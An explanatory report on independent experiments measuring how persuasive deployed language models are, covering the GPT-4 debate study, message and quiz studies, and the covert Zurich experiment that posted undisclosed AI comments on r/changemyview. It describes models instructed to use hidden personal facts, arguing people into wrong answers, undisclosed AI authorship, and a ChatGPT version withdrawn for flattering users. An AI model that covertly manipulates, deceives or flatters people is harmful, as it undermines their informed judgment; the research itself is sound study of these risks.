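# How persuasive deployed language models proved to be in independent tests, 2024–2025, and the covert experiment on Reddit

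## What is being measured, and by whom

In 2024 and 2025, researchers outside the AI companies tested how far publicly available language models can change people's minds. Two of their experiments account for most of the discussion. In one, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues paid participants to hold short written debates against either another person or OpenAI's language model GPT-4. GPT-4 was more persuasive than the human debaters when it had a few personal facts about its opponent. The team posted a preliminary version, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, in March 2024, and the journal *Nature Human Behaviour* published the full study, *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, in May 2025.

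The other experiment took place on r/changemyview (CMV), a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite strangers to argue against it. Between November 2024 and March 2025, a team from the University of Zurich posted comments written by language models there without telling the forum's users. In a short summary, *Can AI Change Your View?*, the team reported that these comments changed people's views several times as often as human comments did. The forum's moderators told users about the experiment on 26 April 2025 and called it "unauthorized". Retraction Watch, a news site that follows problems in published research, covered it two days later in *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*. People have since argued about whether it was more worrying that models can do this or that the team tested it on people who had not agreed to take part.

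A large language model is a program that writes text. Its developers train it to predict how people use language, often from hundreds of billions of words of writing, and then train it further to follow instructions. In *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, Jones and Bergen (2024) review the reasons to expect such a program to be persuasive: its training text contains much writing meant to persuade, it has taken in more facts than any one person could, and it produces arguments quickly and cheaply. But they also note that advertisers and political campaigners have long refined their craft, so a model may add little to the best messages people already write.

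Both teams tested deployed models, meaning models that the public could already use. Salvi and colleagues used a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI offered to outside programmers. The Zurich team used OpenAI's later GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The results carry particular weight because any advertiser, campaign or fraudster with an account has access to the same abilities. A company that finds a worrying ability in an unreleased model can still retrain the model or hold it back.

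Developers also test their own models. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes nine studies with 10,101 participants in which Google DeepMind tested its own model, Gemini 3 Pro. An internal ethics board chaired by independent academics supervised the work. This test reported that the model could manipulate when told to, and there is no reason to dismiss such tests, but a company chooses which of its models to examine and how much to publish. Independent tests, which people who do not work for the developer design and run, remove that conflict of interest but take longer. Salvi and colleagues finished recruiting in April 2024, and by the time the journal published their results, the Zurich team had already experimented with newer models.

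### Persuasion and manipulation

Salvi and colleagues define persuasion as "altering someone's belief, position or opinion on a specific matter." This definition doesn't specify how the change happens, and some writers prefer a narrower one. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) defines persuasion as giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject, and manipulation as bypassing that process by deceiving them.

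El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, divide persuasion into rational persuasion and manipulation. Rational persuasion supplies relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in a way likely to damage the person's ability to decide. A chatbot raising money for a charity uses rational persuasion when it tells a reader how many wells the charity dug last year, because the reader can check the figure and decide that it is too low. Hinting that a decent person would have given already is manipulation, and gives the reader nothing to check. Jones and Bergen add a test from the philosophical literature: someone who has been rationally persuaded understands how and why they changed their mind and endorses the result,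 whereas someone who has been manipulated feels "played" on reflection.

The line between persuasion and manipulation is hard to draw in practice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most theories into those that define manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure, and reports no agreement among them. Defining it as hidden influence excludes guilt trips and nagging, which are not hidden. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) concludes that defining it as "bypassing rationality" excludes some real cases and includes innocent ones. For instance, people often believe what others tell them without consciously reasoning about it, and the speaker is seldom manipulating them. El-Sayed and colleagues describe a fitness coach who cites good medical evidence and shames the client's body in the same session. A model that selects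 only the true facts on one side of a question is also hard to classify, and Jones and Bergen doubt that a clear line can be drawn there.

Most experimenters therefore measure how far people's attitudes change, not how the model changed them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of research on the risks of AI, they generally ask people how far they agree with a statement before and after they read a message or talk with a model. The measured change includes the effects of both honest and manipulative persuasion, which is why Akbulut and colleagues call their measure "persuasive efficacy" rather than manipulative efficacy. They also counted how often the model used manipulative tactics, and the count did not consistently predict how far people's attitudes changed. The size of a change in attitude is thus poor evidence of whether the model was manipulative.

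In the Zurich experiment, CMV users could inspect every argument in a comment but could not see that a machine had written it. That concealment probably counts as manipulation if manipulation means hidden influence, but it might not if manipulation means persuading people with bad reasons. Participants in the GPT-4 debates also did not know at the outset whether they faced a person or a program, but they had given informed consent, and the researchers told them the truth at the end.

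Personalization, also called microtargeting, means fitting a message to known or inferred facts about its reader. It can help only if people respond differently to the same message, and some political scientists dispute that they do. Salvi and colleagues asked participants for their gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation, and in some debates passed the answers to the opponent. The Zurich team had a language model guess each user's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from the user's last 100 posts and comments, without asking the user. Personalization can serve either kind of persuasion, since good teachers also choose examples to suit the pupil.

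### Random assignment and the comparison group

People may change their answers without being persuaded, because they think again or read the question differently the second time. To account for this, researchers assign treatments at random. With enough people, the groups then start out alike on average, in age and politics and also in traits that nobody measured, such as stubbornness. If the groups differ afterwards by more than chance would explain, the treatment caused the difference. The GPT-4 study randomized each participant's opponent, the topic, the side the participant had to argue, and whether the opponent saw the personal facts.

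The meaning of the difference depends on the comparison group. Salvi and colleagues compared GPT-4 with human debaters, so their figures show whether the model is more persuasive than a person. Akbulut and colleagues compared Gemini with a set of information cards, which is closer to testing whether a conversation is more persuasive than a leaflet. In one experiment in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, people's beliefs about the answers to trivia questions moved by 17 percentage points after they talked with a model and by 9 after they talked with another person. The model's effect can therefore be reported as 17 points, or as 8 points more than a person's. On CMV, the Zurich team randomly assigned posts to receive one of three kinds of AI comment, but took its human baseline from comments that ordinary users had chosen to write.

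The studies also differ in setting. The GPT-4 debates were a survey experiment, in which recruited participants knew they were in a study and answered questions before and after debating. The Zurich project was a field experiment, which randomly assigns treatments in people's ordinary surroundings. Its team chose the field because paid participants who know researchers are watching may not behave as they normally would. Salvi and colleagues concede much of this point, and call their debate study a proof of concept rather than a realistic evaluation of persuasion "in the wild."

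### Points, odds and intervals

The simplest measure of persuasion is the shift on an attitude scale. Suppose 200 people rate the statement "the town should close its high street to cars" from 0 to 100, and the average is 40. Half of them, chosen at random, then chat with a model that argues for closing the street, while the other half chat with it about gardening. Afterwards the first group averages 52 and the second averages 43. The second group moved 3 points without any persuasion, so the effect of the argument is 12 minus 3, or 9 points. Researchers usually call these percentage points, although the ratings aren't percentages.

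An average shift of nine points could mean that everyone moved a little or that a few people moved a long way. It does not mean that 9 percent of people changed sides. Simon, describing a British experiment with an average shift of about 10 points, compares it to entering a bar mildly opposed to beer and leaving lukewarm about it. The significance of a ten-point shift also depends on the statement being tested. In *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?*, Goel (2025) distinguishes the belief that immigrants commit more crimes than citizens, which evidence can correct, from the attitude that there is too much immigration, which may rest on ideas of fairness or national identity.

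Salvi and colleagues report an odds ratio, which is easier to misread. The odds of an event are the number of times it happens divided by the number of times it doesn't, and an odds ratio of 1 means two groups have the same odds. If 100 people debate a human and 40 end up agreeing with their opponent, the odds of agreement are 40 to 60, or 0.67. If another 100 debate a model and 55 end up agreeing, the odds are 55 to 45, or 1.22. Dividing 1.22 by 0.67 gives an odds ratio of about 1.83, which a journalist could accurately report as "83 percent higher odds." But the share of people who agreed rose only from 40 to 55 percent, which is 15 percentage points, or 38 percent more people.

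In the real study, participants answered on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), so no single cutoff separated the persuaded from the unpersuaded. The researchers first reversed the scores of everyone who had argued for the proposition, replacing an answer *A* with 6 − *A*, so that a higher score always meant closer to the opponent's side. They then used a statistical model to estimate how much each kind of opponent raised or lowered the odds of scoring above 1, above 2, above 3 and above 4, given the participant's answer before the debate.

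Any such estimate comes from a limited number of people, and repeating the study with different people would give a somewhat different figure. A 95 percent confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range. If researchers repeated a study many times and calculated the interval each time, about 95 in 100 of the intervals would contain the true value. Salvi and colleagues estimated 81.2 percent higher odds for GPT-4 with personal facts than for human debaters, with an interval from 26.0 to 160.7 percent, which is very wide but entirely above zero. The *Author Correction* they published in September 2026 puts the difference between GPT-4 with personal facts and GPT-4 without them at 48.7 percent, with an interval from −2.9 to +127.6 percent. Those data are compatible with a large benefit from personalization and also with none.

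### How r/changemyview works

CMV has its own measure of persuasion, which its users invented for their own purposes. The forum opened in January 2013 and had almost four million members by the time of the Zurich experiment. *Winning Arguments* (Tan, Niculae and colleagues, 2016) gives the standard description of how it works. A user, known as the original poster, states an opinion and explains it in at least 500 characters. Posters accept that they may be wrong or want help changing their view, and the rules require them to answer challengers promptly. Every direct reply must challenge some part of the view or, according to The Next Web (2019), ask a clarifying question. Replies further down the thread may agree with the poster or start side arguments.

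When a comment changes the poster's view, the poster replies with a delta (Δ, the mathematical symbol for change) and explains how and why. A program called DeltaBot confirms the award and keeps a public ranking of the users who have earned the most. Other readers can also award deltas, but Tan and colleagues counted only those from original posters.

Researchers can then calculate the share of comments that earn a delta. If a team posts 200 comments and 20 earn one, the share is 10 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 7 to 15 percent. With 2,000 comments and 200 deltas, the share would be the same, but the interval would narrow to about 9 to 11 percent. If 6 of 200 comments by ordinary users earn a delta, their share is 3 percent, and the team's share is a little over three times as large, or 7 percentage points higher. Low shares are normal on CMV. The average discussion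 that Tan and colleagues studied had 54 replies, and posters who gave any deltas gave 1.5 on average, so most replies earn no delta even in discussions where at least one does.

Timing also matters. Tan and colleagues found that in discussions with at least ten challengers, the first two were about three times as likely to win a delta as the tenth. The pattern held among people commenting on CMV for the first time, so the experience of regular users does not explain it. A program that can answer every new post within minutes has an advantage that may be unrelated to its arguments.

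A delta is also a coarse measure. *Change My View?* (2026), a study of archived CMV discussions, distinguishes posters who abandon their view from those who qualify it and those who merely concede a good point, and any of them may award a delta. According to the same study, a yes-or-no mark from a single person almost certainly misses smaller changes of mind, and the forum attracts people who enjoy arguing in good faith. No formula converts deltas into points on a survey scale. Someone whose answer to a survey question falls from 70 to 60 has moved as much as the average participant in Simon's British example, but might well have awarded no delta on CMV. Another poster might award a delta for a clever objection and still give the same survey answer as before.

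## The controlled debates between people and GPT-4

Francesco Salvi, Manoel Horta Ribeiro, Riccardo Gallotti and Robert West tested whether a language model or a person was more persuasive in the same task. In most earlier experiments, participants read finished texts by humans or models, and researchers compared how much each kind changed their opinions. Salvi and colleagues wanted to test live exchanges because companies train commercial models to hold conversations. The four researchers worked at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, at the Fondazione Bruno Kessler in Trento and at Princeton University. EPFL's research ethics committee approved the study.

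Between December 2023 and April 2024, the researchers recruited 900 adults in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Participants gave informed consent, earned $3.15 for a session that typically took 16 minutes, and could take part only once. About 45 percent were under 35, and fewer than 5 percent were 65 or older.

### How a debate worked

Each participant first answered the survey that supplied the six personal facts, from gender to political affiliation. Every five minutes, the study's website randomly assigned an opponent, a topic and a side to everyone who had finished. Participants then had a minute to rate the proposition from 1 to 5 before they learned which side they would argue. The debate lasted ten minutes and followed a simplified version of the format used in academic competitions, with four minutes for an opening argument,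 three for a rebuttal and three for a conclusion. Afterwards, participants rated the proposition again, guessed whether they had faced a person or an AI, and learned the answer. The researchers had told them to concentrate on being persuasive rather than on working out whether their opponent was human.

The topics were 30 questions about American politics and society that anyone could argue without research, such as whether the rich should pay more taxes or whether the penny should stay in circulation. The team rejected questions that were too technical, such as whether the Senate should keep the filibuster. It then had 60 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, another paid-task website, rate 60 candidate questions, and dropped the 10 with the most lopsided opinions and the 20 rated least debatable. It sorted the remaining 30 into three groups of ten by opinion strength, the average distance of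 the raters' answers from the neutral score of 3.

This gives a 2 × 2 × 3 design, in which the opponent was a person or GPT-4, the opponent did or did not receive the six facts, and the topic came from the low-, medium- or high-strength group. Each of the 12 combinations had 50 debates, for a total of 600. The 300 debates against GPT-4 had one participant each and the 300 between people had two, for a total of 900 participants. When two people debated, at most one received facts about the other. The main analysis excludes the 150 people who received facts but includes their opponents, so it covers 750 participants.

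Salvi and colleagues gave GPT-4 short instructions, which they print in full in their preprint. They told the model to pretend to be in an online debate, write only one or two sentences per round, and not address its opponent directly unless the opponent did so first. In the personalized debates they also listed the six facts, marked political orientation "important!", and told the model to use the facts "astutely" but never mention them or reveal that it knew them. The tailoring was therefore a hidden influence on the opponent, even when every argument was sound.

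### Scoring one debate

Suppose a participant draws the question "Should students have to wear school uniforms?" and answers 4 because she mildly agrees. The website assigns her the side in favor, so her opponent argues against uniforms. After the debate, she answers 3. To measure her agreement with her opponent, the researchers subtract both answers from 6. Her score rises from 6 − 4 = 2 before the debate to 6 − 3 = 3 after it, which means she moved one point toward her opponent.

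If the website had instead assigned her the side against uniforms, her opponent would have argued in favor. Her answers would keep their original values, 4 before the debate and 3 after, so the same change of mind would count as a move of one point away from her opponent's position.

In this second version, she already agreed with her opponent when the debate began. The website assigned sides without regard to people's views, so this must have happened often, and some of the measured persuasion consists of people keeping or strengthening an opinion they already held. The rescaling also assumes that someone who rates a proposition 4 would rate its opposite 2.

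### The main results

The baseline for every comparison is a debate between two people who knew nothing about each other. The table shows how much each of the other kinds of opponent raised or lowered the odds that a participant ended up closer to the opponent's side. The last column gives the estimates from the 2024 preprint.

| Opponent | Change in odds | 95% confidence interval | P | Preprint |
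|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with personal facts | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% | below 0.01 | +81.7% |
| GPT-4 without personal facts | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% | 0.30 | +21.3% |
| Person with personal facts | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% | 0.38 | −17.4% |

The P-value is the probability of finding a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were no real difference. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant when P is below 0.05. Only the result for GPT-4 with personal facts met that standard.

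Salvi and colleagues describe GPT-4 without personal information about its opponents as "on par" with humans, which is somewhat stronger than the evidence supports. The interval around their estimate includes both a small disadvantage for the model and an advantage nearly as large as the one they found for the personalized version. *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models*, which pools studies that compared models and people directly, also found no clear overall difference between them.

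When the preprint appeared, the team had completed only 110 of the 150 debates in which a person held the facts. The preprint therefore covered 820 participants, and the other 40 debates added the remaining 80. The late data changed the estimate for that group from −17.4 to −15.7 percent. They also slightly changed the two GPT-4 estimates, although those debates were already complete, because the researchers fitted one statistical model to all the conditions. The conclusions were the same in both versions.

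### Where the figure of 64 percent comes from

The article's abstract leads with a percentage, since few readers think in odds. It reports that GPT-4 with personal facts was more persuasive than a human "64.4% of the time", excluding cases where the two were equally persuasive. This percentage follows from the odds ratio. Odds 81.2 percent higher mean an odds ratio of 1.812, and 1.812 ÷ (1 + 1.812) = 0.644.

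The invented example from the previous section shows why this division works. In it, 40 of 100 people agreed with a human opponent and 55 of 100 agreed with a model. If we pick one person at random from each group, the chance that only the person who debated the model agrees is 0.55 × 0.60, or 33 percent. The chance that only the person who debated a human agrees is 0.45 × 0.40, or 18 percent. In the other 49 percent of pairs, both agree or both disagree. So when only one person in a pair agrees, that person debated the model in 33 of every 51 cases, or about 65 percent. Dividing the odds ratio of 1.83 by 2.83 gives the same answer.

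In this example the model does better in only a third of all pairs, but in 65 percent of pairs that are not ties. Ties are common in the real study too, because participants had only five possible answers. This also makes the division an approximation, and its result is usually slightly high.

Nobody judged a winner in these debates. The 64 percent figure compares two different participants, one who debated GPT-4 and one who debated a person, so it does not mean that GPT-4 won 64 percent of its debates. Some coverage missed this. Ticong (2025), in *'Fascinating and Terrifying': AI Wins 64% of Online Arguments Compared to Humans*, wrote that GPT-4 "outperformed human opponents in 64% of structured debates". The press release from Springer Nature, which publishes the journal, also misreported the result. As carried in Scimex's *Could ChatGPT be more persuasive than people?*, it describes GPT-4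 in one place as more persuasive 64 percent of the time, without mentioning ties, and in another as "64.4% more persuasive", which is a different claim and false.

### Most debates hardened opinions

Participants' average ratings moved very little. The odds describe how GPT-4 compared with people, not how many participants it won over. In the preprint, Salvi and colleagues report that participants who debated a person moved 0.22 points away from their opponent on the five-point scale, toward the side they had been arguing themselves. Those who debated GPT-4 when it had personal facts about them moved 0.14 points toward its side. In the other two conditions, the average also moved away from the opponent. Individual changes varied far more, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of about 1.2 points.

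The gap between −0.22 and +0.14 is 0.36 points, so more than half of GPT-4's advantage over people came from offsetting a drift in the opposite direction. A simpler analysis in the journal article gives the same gap, with an interval from 0.12 to 0.60.

The researchers suspect that participants partly persuaded themselves, since they wrote their own arguments before reading their opponent's. Earlier studies also found that people's opinions harden when they express them or meet disagreement. The experiment cannot separate these effects from the opponent's influence, because it had no group that rated a proposition twice without debating it. The comparison between opponents is still fair, since everyone had to write for an assigned side. But someone who asks a chatbot about school uniforms does not normally spend ten minutes writing arguments against what it says, so the 0.14 points may poorly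 predict the effect of an ordinary conversation.

### Did the personal facts make the difference?

Press coverage and the original article both focused on personalization. Salvi and colleagues reported in the article that GPT-4 with personal facts was more persuasive than both people and GPT-4 without the facts, with P = 0.04 for the second comparison, the same value as in the preprint. But they had made a calculation error, and their 2026 correction puts the value at 0.0678, which is not significant.

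A P-value of 0.07 is not much weaker evidence than one of 0.04, and the data lean toward a benefit from the facts. The correction matters because so much of the article's argument depended on this comparison. Personalized GPT-4 beat people and plain GPT-4 did not, but this does not show that the facts helped, because one result can be just significant and another far from significant without any clear difference between the two. Only a direct comparison can show that the facts helped, and this one was inconclusive.

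In the corrected text, the researchers say that they cannot establish from this comparison that personalization adds anything, and they advise caution about attributing the whole advantage to it. They attribute the uncertainty to the small number of participants in each condition. They had not calculated the required sample size in advance, and had chosen one similar to those in earlier studies. The correction still says that GPT-4 used personal information "more effectively than humans". That claim compares GPT-4's apparent gain from having personal information with people's apparent loss, and neither is clearly different from zero. A later paper, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), attributes more of models' persuasive power to training and prompting than to personalization.

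If the facts did help, GPT-4's writing style does not show how. The team compared the texts using software that counts words associated with, for example, emotion or analytical thinking, and the model's writing looked much the same with the facts as without them. Salvi and colleagues call the mechanism an open question, but they hypothesize that the facts changed which issues GPT-4 raised rather than its style. On universal basic income, for instance, a model might stress economic growth to a Republican and fairness to a Democrat while writing in the same dry style.

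### How GPT-4 argued, and who noticed

GPT-4 relied on logic and facts, while the human debaters told more stories, offered more support and trust, and appealed more often to what they had in common with their opponents. People also said "I" and "you" more, and wrote longer texts that were easier to read. Some of these differences follow from the instructions, which limited GPT-4 to one or two sentences and discouraged it from addressing its opponent. The researchers point out that different instructions could make a model sound warmer, and perhaps more persuasive.

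GPT-4's style made it recognizable, and participants who debated it correctly identified it about three times in four. Those who debated a person identified their opponent as human 52 percent of the time, no better than chance.

People who believed their opponent was an AI also had 37.4 percent higher odds of agreeing with it more after the debate than people who believed they had faced a human. The same pattern appears among participants who actually debated a person. On average, those who mistook that person for an AI moved 0.10 points away from their opponent's position, compared with 0.29 points for those who recognized a human. Perhaps people concede a point more easily when they think they are not losing to another person. Or perhaps participants who met a well-made argument concluded that a machine had written it. The study did not randomize what people believed about their opponents,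 so its results cannot show which explanation is right.

The first explanation would weaken the main result, because GPT-4 might have gained from being recognized as an AI rather than from arguing well. Salvi and colleagues repeated the analysis, accounting for what participants believed about their opponent. The advantage of personalized GPT-4 over people fell only slightly, from 81.2 to 70.2 percent, with an interval from 17.8 to 146.0 percent. This is reassuring but not decisive, because participants formed their beliefs during the debate, and the arguments that persuaded them may also have shaped those beliefs. A cleaner test, which the researchers propose for future work, would tell some participants at the start whom they were facing.

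### Strongly held opinions

GPT-4 with personal facts had a clear advantage over people on low- and medium-strength topics. On high-strength topics, the estimate was 64.2 percent higher odds, with an interval from −14.7 to +216.1 percent and P = 0.14. That estimate is not far below the overall 81.2 percent, and a wide interval is to be expected because each group contains only a third of the debates. The result therefore does not establish that strong opinions protected people.

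The grouping is also doubtful. The preprint lists abortion and the death penalty as low-strength topics and school uniforms as a high-strength one, an order many Americans would reverse. Salvi and colleagues acknowledge in the preprint that the groups matched very poorly with how strongly participants felt.

They also looked at which participants changed their answer in either direction. People who began with a moderate opinion, a 2 or a 4, had 73.3 percent higher odds of changing than people who began at the neutral 3. Those who began at 1 or 5 were about as likely to change as those who began at 3. Participants changed their answers less often on topics that the Mechanical Turk raters had said they knew well. Familiarity with a subject may make people less likely to change their opinion than strong feeling does, but this analysis was exploratory and does not show who did the persuading.

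### Handicaps on the human side

Because the baseline is a human debater, anything that made people argue badly would make GPT-4 look better. Randomly assigning sides could have done this, since many people had to defend a position they did not hold and may have done so half-heartedly. The researchers first added the human opponents' own opinions to the analysis and found no significant effect on how persuasive they were (P = 0.22). They then kept only the opponents who happened to draw the side they already believed in. Against them, personalized GPT-4 had odds 122.8 percent higher, with an interval from 6.2 to 367.3 percent. If insincerity explained GPT-4's advantage, the advantage should have disappeared in this comparison. It did not, but the interval is too wide to show whether it shrank or grew.

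Time pressure is harder to dismiss, and Salvi and colleagues did not check for its effect. People had three or four minutes to read their opponent's text, think and type, and those given six facts about the opponent got no extra time to work out how to use them. This may be why people with the facts did no better than people without them. It also limits what the study can show about human personalization, since a campaign consultant would have days. On the other hand, speed is an advantage of language models, and a test that gave people an afternoon for each reply would hide it. GPT-4 also had a handicap, since it could write only one or two sentences at a time.

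The human debaters were ordinary Prolific users rather than experts. The researchers suggested testing competitive debaters and political campaign workers. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) describes such experiments, in which newer AI systems beat professional canvassers and championship debaters.

Human debaters could also have blurred the comparison by using a chatbot. The rules forbade it, and the researchers read every debate. They discarded and replaced 20 debates in which a participant had clearly used a language model or copied text, and another 13 with empty, nonsensical or incomplete answers. They may have missed some careful cheating. If so, the human baseline contains a little AI writing, and the study probably understates the difference between GPT-4 and unaided people.

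### Paid participants and a changed plan

The participants knew that researchers were watching, and they debated anonymously, in fixed rounds, on a topic they had not chosen. Salvi and colleagues cite research that rates the quality of Prolific's data above that of competing services, but they acknowledge that Prolific's users differ from both the US population and the users of any particular social network.

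The team had preregistered the study, publicly recording its plan before collecting data, which makes it harder for researchers to try several analyses and report the most impressive one. It planned a 3 × 3 design with three kinds of opponent (a person, GPT-4, and GPT-4 with personal facts) and three groups of topics. If resources allowed, the team might also give the facts to some human debaters on a sample of topics. It ultimately ran that condition in full and described the whole study as 2 × 2 × 3.

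The change looks harmless, because it added a comparison and removed none. The researchers also ran the analysis they had originally planned. The results were consistent, except that the advantage of personalized GPT-4 was significant in all three topic groups, including the high-strength one. Whether the model had a demonstrable advantage on high-strength topics therefore depends on which of two reasonable analyses one prefers. The team published its data and code, so anyone can rerun both.

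### What outside experts said

Carlos Carrasco-Farré of Toulouse Business School was among the outside researchers who commented when the article came out in May 2025. In Science Media Centre Spain's *In online debates, GPT-4 can be more persuasive than humans* (2025), he said that people need time and effort to adapt an argument to each audience, while GPT-4 can do it instantly and on a large scale. He compared the problem to targeted advertising and suggested that regulators might respond to it in the same way. His point about speed and scale holds whether or not the tailoring works. He also took it as proven that the model could adapt its arguments to win people over. That was a fair reading of the article at the time, but it claims more than the corrected version does.

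Sander van der Linden, a social psychologist at Cambridge, was more cautious about personalization. He told the Guardian, in an article that also appeared as TrendingPulseNews' *AI can be more persuasive than humans in debates, scientists find* (2025), that the study reopened the discussion of "potential mass manipulation of public opinion" through personalized conversations. But he noted that other research, including his own, had traced models' persuasiveness to analytical reasoning and evidence, and that one study had found no benefit from personal information. The analysis of GPT-4's style found that it used logic and facts heavily, which fits his account.

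David Losada, a computer scientist at the Spanish research center CiTIUS, questioned whether a real persuader could get facts such as ethnicity or political affiliation. A persuader can have a model guess such facts from what people post online, as the Zurich team did. But guesses are less accurate than survey answers, so the debates may overstate what a persuader could do with guesses. Losada also wanted the experiment repeated in other languages and with people from other countries.

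Josep Curto of the Open University of Catalonia asked for tests of other companies' models, including Llama and Claude. He also wanted to know what happens when a model gathers information about its user during a conversation, which he called the usual situation. According to Science Media Centre Spain, he was also worried about flattery, which he thought would be more dangerous combined with persuasion. OpenAI had recently withdrawn a version of ChatGPT because it flattered its users. The GPT-4 debates could hardly have tested that combination, since the model's task was to contradict whatever its opponent argued.

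## Other experiments that set models against human persuaders

Salvi and colleagues tested GPT-4 against ordinary Prolific users who had three or four minutes for each reply. Skilled persuaders, or people writing in another format, might have done better. Other teams have tested both possibilities, with models from GPT-3 to systems released in 2026.

### Written messages

The earliest of these comparisons took place before OpenAI released GPT-4. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) reports three survey experiments conducted with 4,829 Americans in November and December 2022. For the first, GPT-3 wrote 50 messages of about 200 words in favor of banning smoking in public places, and people recruited through Prolific wrote another 50 from the same instructions. The human writers all leaned toward the ban already and knew that whoever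 wrote the most persuasive message would earn $100. Other participants rated their support for the ban from 0 to 100, read one message chosen at random, and rated their support again. The second experiment used the same design with GPT-3.5 and a ban on assault weapons, while the third had no human writers.

Compared with a neutral text, GPT-3's messages raised support for the smoking ban by 3.6 points and the human messages by 3.4. For the assault weapons ban, the figures were 1.8 and 2.4. Neither gap was statistically significant, and the confidence intervals rule out a difference of much more than two points in either direction. These results are better evidence that models and people were equally persuasive than the GPT-4 debates, because the interval for GPT-4 without personal facts was very wide.

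Robb Willer, one of the researchers, did not think shifts of this size would "destabilize society" (Walsh, 2025, *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*). He was more concerned that the AI messages had worked best on people who already supported the policy, which could deepen political divisions.

About 94 percent of people who read AI messages about assault weapons thought a human had written them. Walsh also describes experiments by Louise Lu, Zakary Tormala and Adam Duhachek, who gave all readers the same message opposing the readers' own position but told some that an AI had written it and others that a person had. Readers were more open to the message when they thought it came from an AI. This supports the idea that people concede more easily to a machine than to a person, which the GPT-4 debates could not test, although Lu and colleagues measured openness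 to the other side rather than changes of opinion.

Bai and colleagues suggested that experts might still write better messages than a model. Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*. They asked eight American political consultants for messages of under 200 words arguing for or against three statements: that vaccine mandates are a good response to pandemics, that US elections are rigged, and that deportation is a good solution to illegal immigration. GPT-4 wrote on the same topics, sometimes in its own voice and sometimes as a partisan Democrat or Republican. The 4,955 American participants included roughly equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, and everyone outside a control group read one message on each topic.

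Writing as a partisan of the reader's own party did little to make GPT-4 more persuasive. On a 100-point scale, these messages moved readers about 1.2 points more than messages in its own voice when they argued for the statements, and about 1.3 points less when they argued against them, but neither difference was significant. One reason may be that its role-playing was unconvincing, since readers identified the intended party only 46 percent of the time.

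Even without adopting a persona, GPT-4 beat the consultants by 3.0 points when arguing for the statements and 2.4 points when arguing against them. But the advantage came almost entirely from messages that favored the political right. When GPT-4 wrote as a partisan of the reader's party, it beat the consultants by 6.7 points when arguing that elections are rigged, 5.9 points against vaccine mandates and 4.9 points for deportations. When it argued the opposite positions, it led by about 1.2 points on vaccine mandates but trailed by 1.6 points on elections and 1.1 points on deportations, and none of those three differences was significant.

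All eight consultants were Democrats, because the researchers had trouble recruiting conservatives. Hackenburg and colleagues checked whether the consultants had put less effort into the right-leaning messages, and found them about as long as the others. The similar length is weak reassurance, since a person can write 190 words for a position without knowing what would appeal to people who might hold it. The left-leaning messages are the fairer test, and on those GPT-4 and the consultants were about equally persuasive.

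The experiment had thousands of readers but only 18 human messages, three for each position, so one weak message could noticeably lower an average. Recruiting more readers would not fix that. The researchers also note that consultants often work in teams, may spend weeks on a message, and are more used to writing slogans and speeches than paragraphs of 8 to 12 sentences.

### A quiz with right and wrong answers

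*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Schoenegger and colleagues, 2025) tested persuasion with a quiz, which let the researchers measure whether people were right to change their minds. That can't be measured on most political questions. The paper was first released as *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, and the revised version covers a second model. Participants earned a reward for answering ten questions about trivia, optical illusions and forecasts of future events while chatting with a partner, who was either Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person with a financial incentive to persuade. The partner argued for the right answer on some questions and a wrong one on others. A comparison group of 180 people took the quiz alone.

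The table shows the percentage of questions that participants answered correctly.

| Partner | Arguing for the right answer | Arguing for a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 78.0 | 62.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4 | 55.1 |
| None | 70.2 | 70.2 |

Claude helped people more than human partners did when it argued for the truth, and misled them more when it argued against it. People who scored 70 percent alone could gain at most 30 points but could lose 70, so the figures do not show that Claude was better at misleading people than at informing them.

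The second model, DeepSeek v3, did less well. Participants gave the answer it argued for 62.6 percent of the time, compared with 59.3 percent for human partners, and the difference was not significant. DeepSeek had a clear advantage only when arguing for wrong answers, which participants gave 34.7 percent of the time, compared with 28.2 percent for human partners. The comparison is also weaker because the team reused the human persuaders from the first experiment.

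The human persuaders do not seem to have worked very hard, despite the money. They wrote an average of 14 words per question, while Claude wrote 70. This difference in length may explain some of Claude's advantage, but length cannot explain GPT-4's advantage in the debates, because the people there wrote more than the model.

Claude's advantage also shrank during the quiz. On the first question, participants followed its advice about 13 points more often than they followed a person's. The gap narrowed by about one point per question, which would leave about four points by the tenth. The decline was clear only where Claude argued for wrong answers. After participants had stayed at least 80 percent confident in the right answer while Claude argued for a wrong one, they gave the answer it argued for 60.5 percent of the time, down from 72.6 percent. The same experience with a human partner made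 almost no difference. These analyses were exploratory, but they suggest that people learn to distrust a model they have caught misleading them. Single-conversation experiments like the GPT-4 debates could not have detected this.

### What happens when researchers average the studies

These results range from a tie to a clear advantage for the model. *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models*, which appeared in December 2025, combines seven studies with 17,422 participants and 12 comparisons between models and people. It includes the comparisons by Bai and colleagues, the GPT-4 debates and the quiz with Claude, but not the role-play study.

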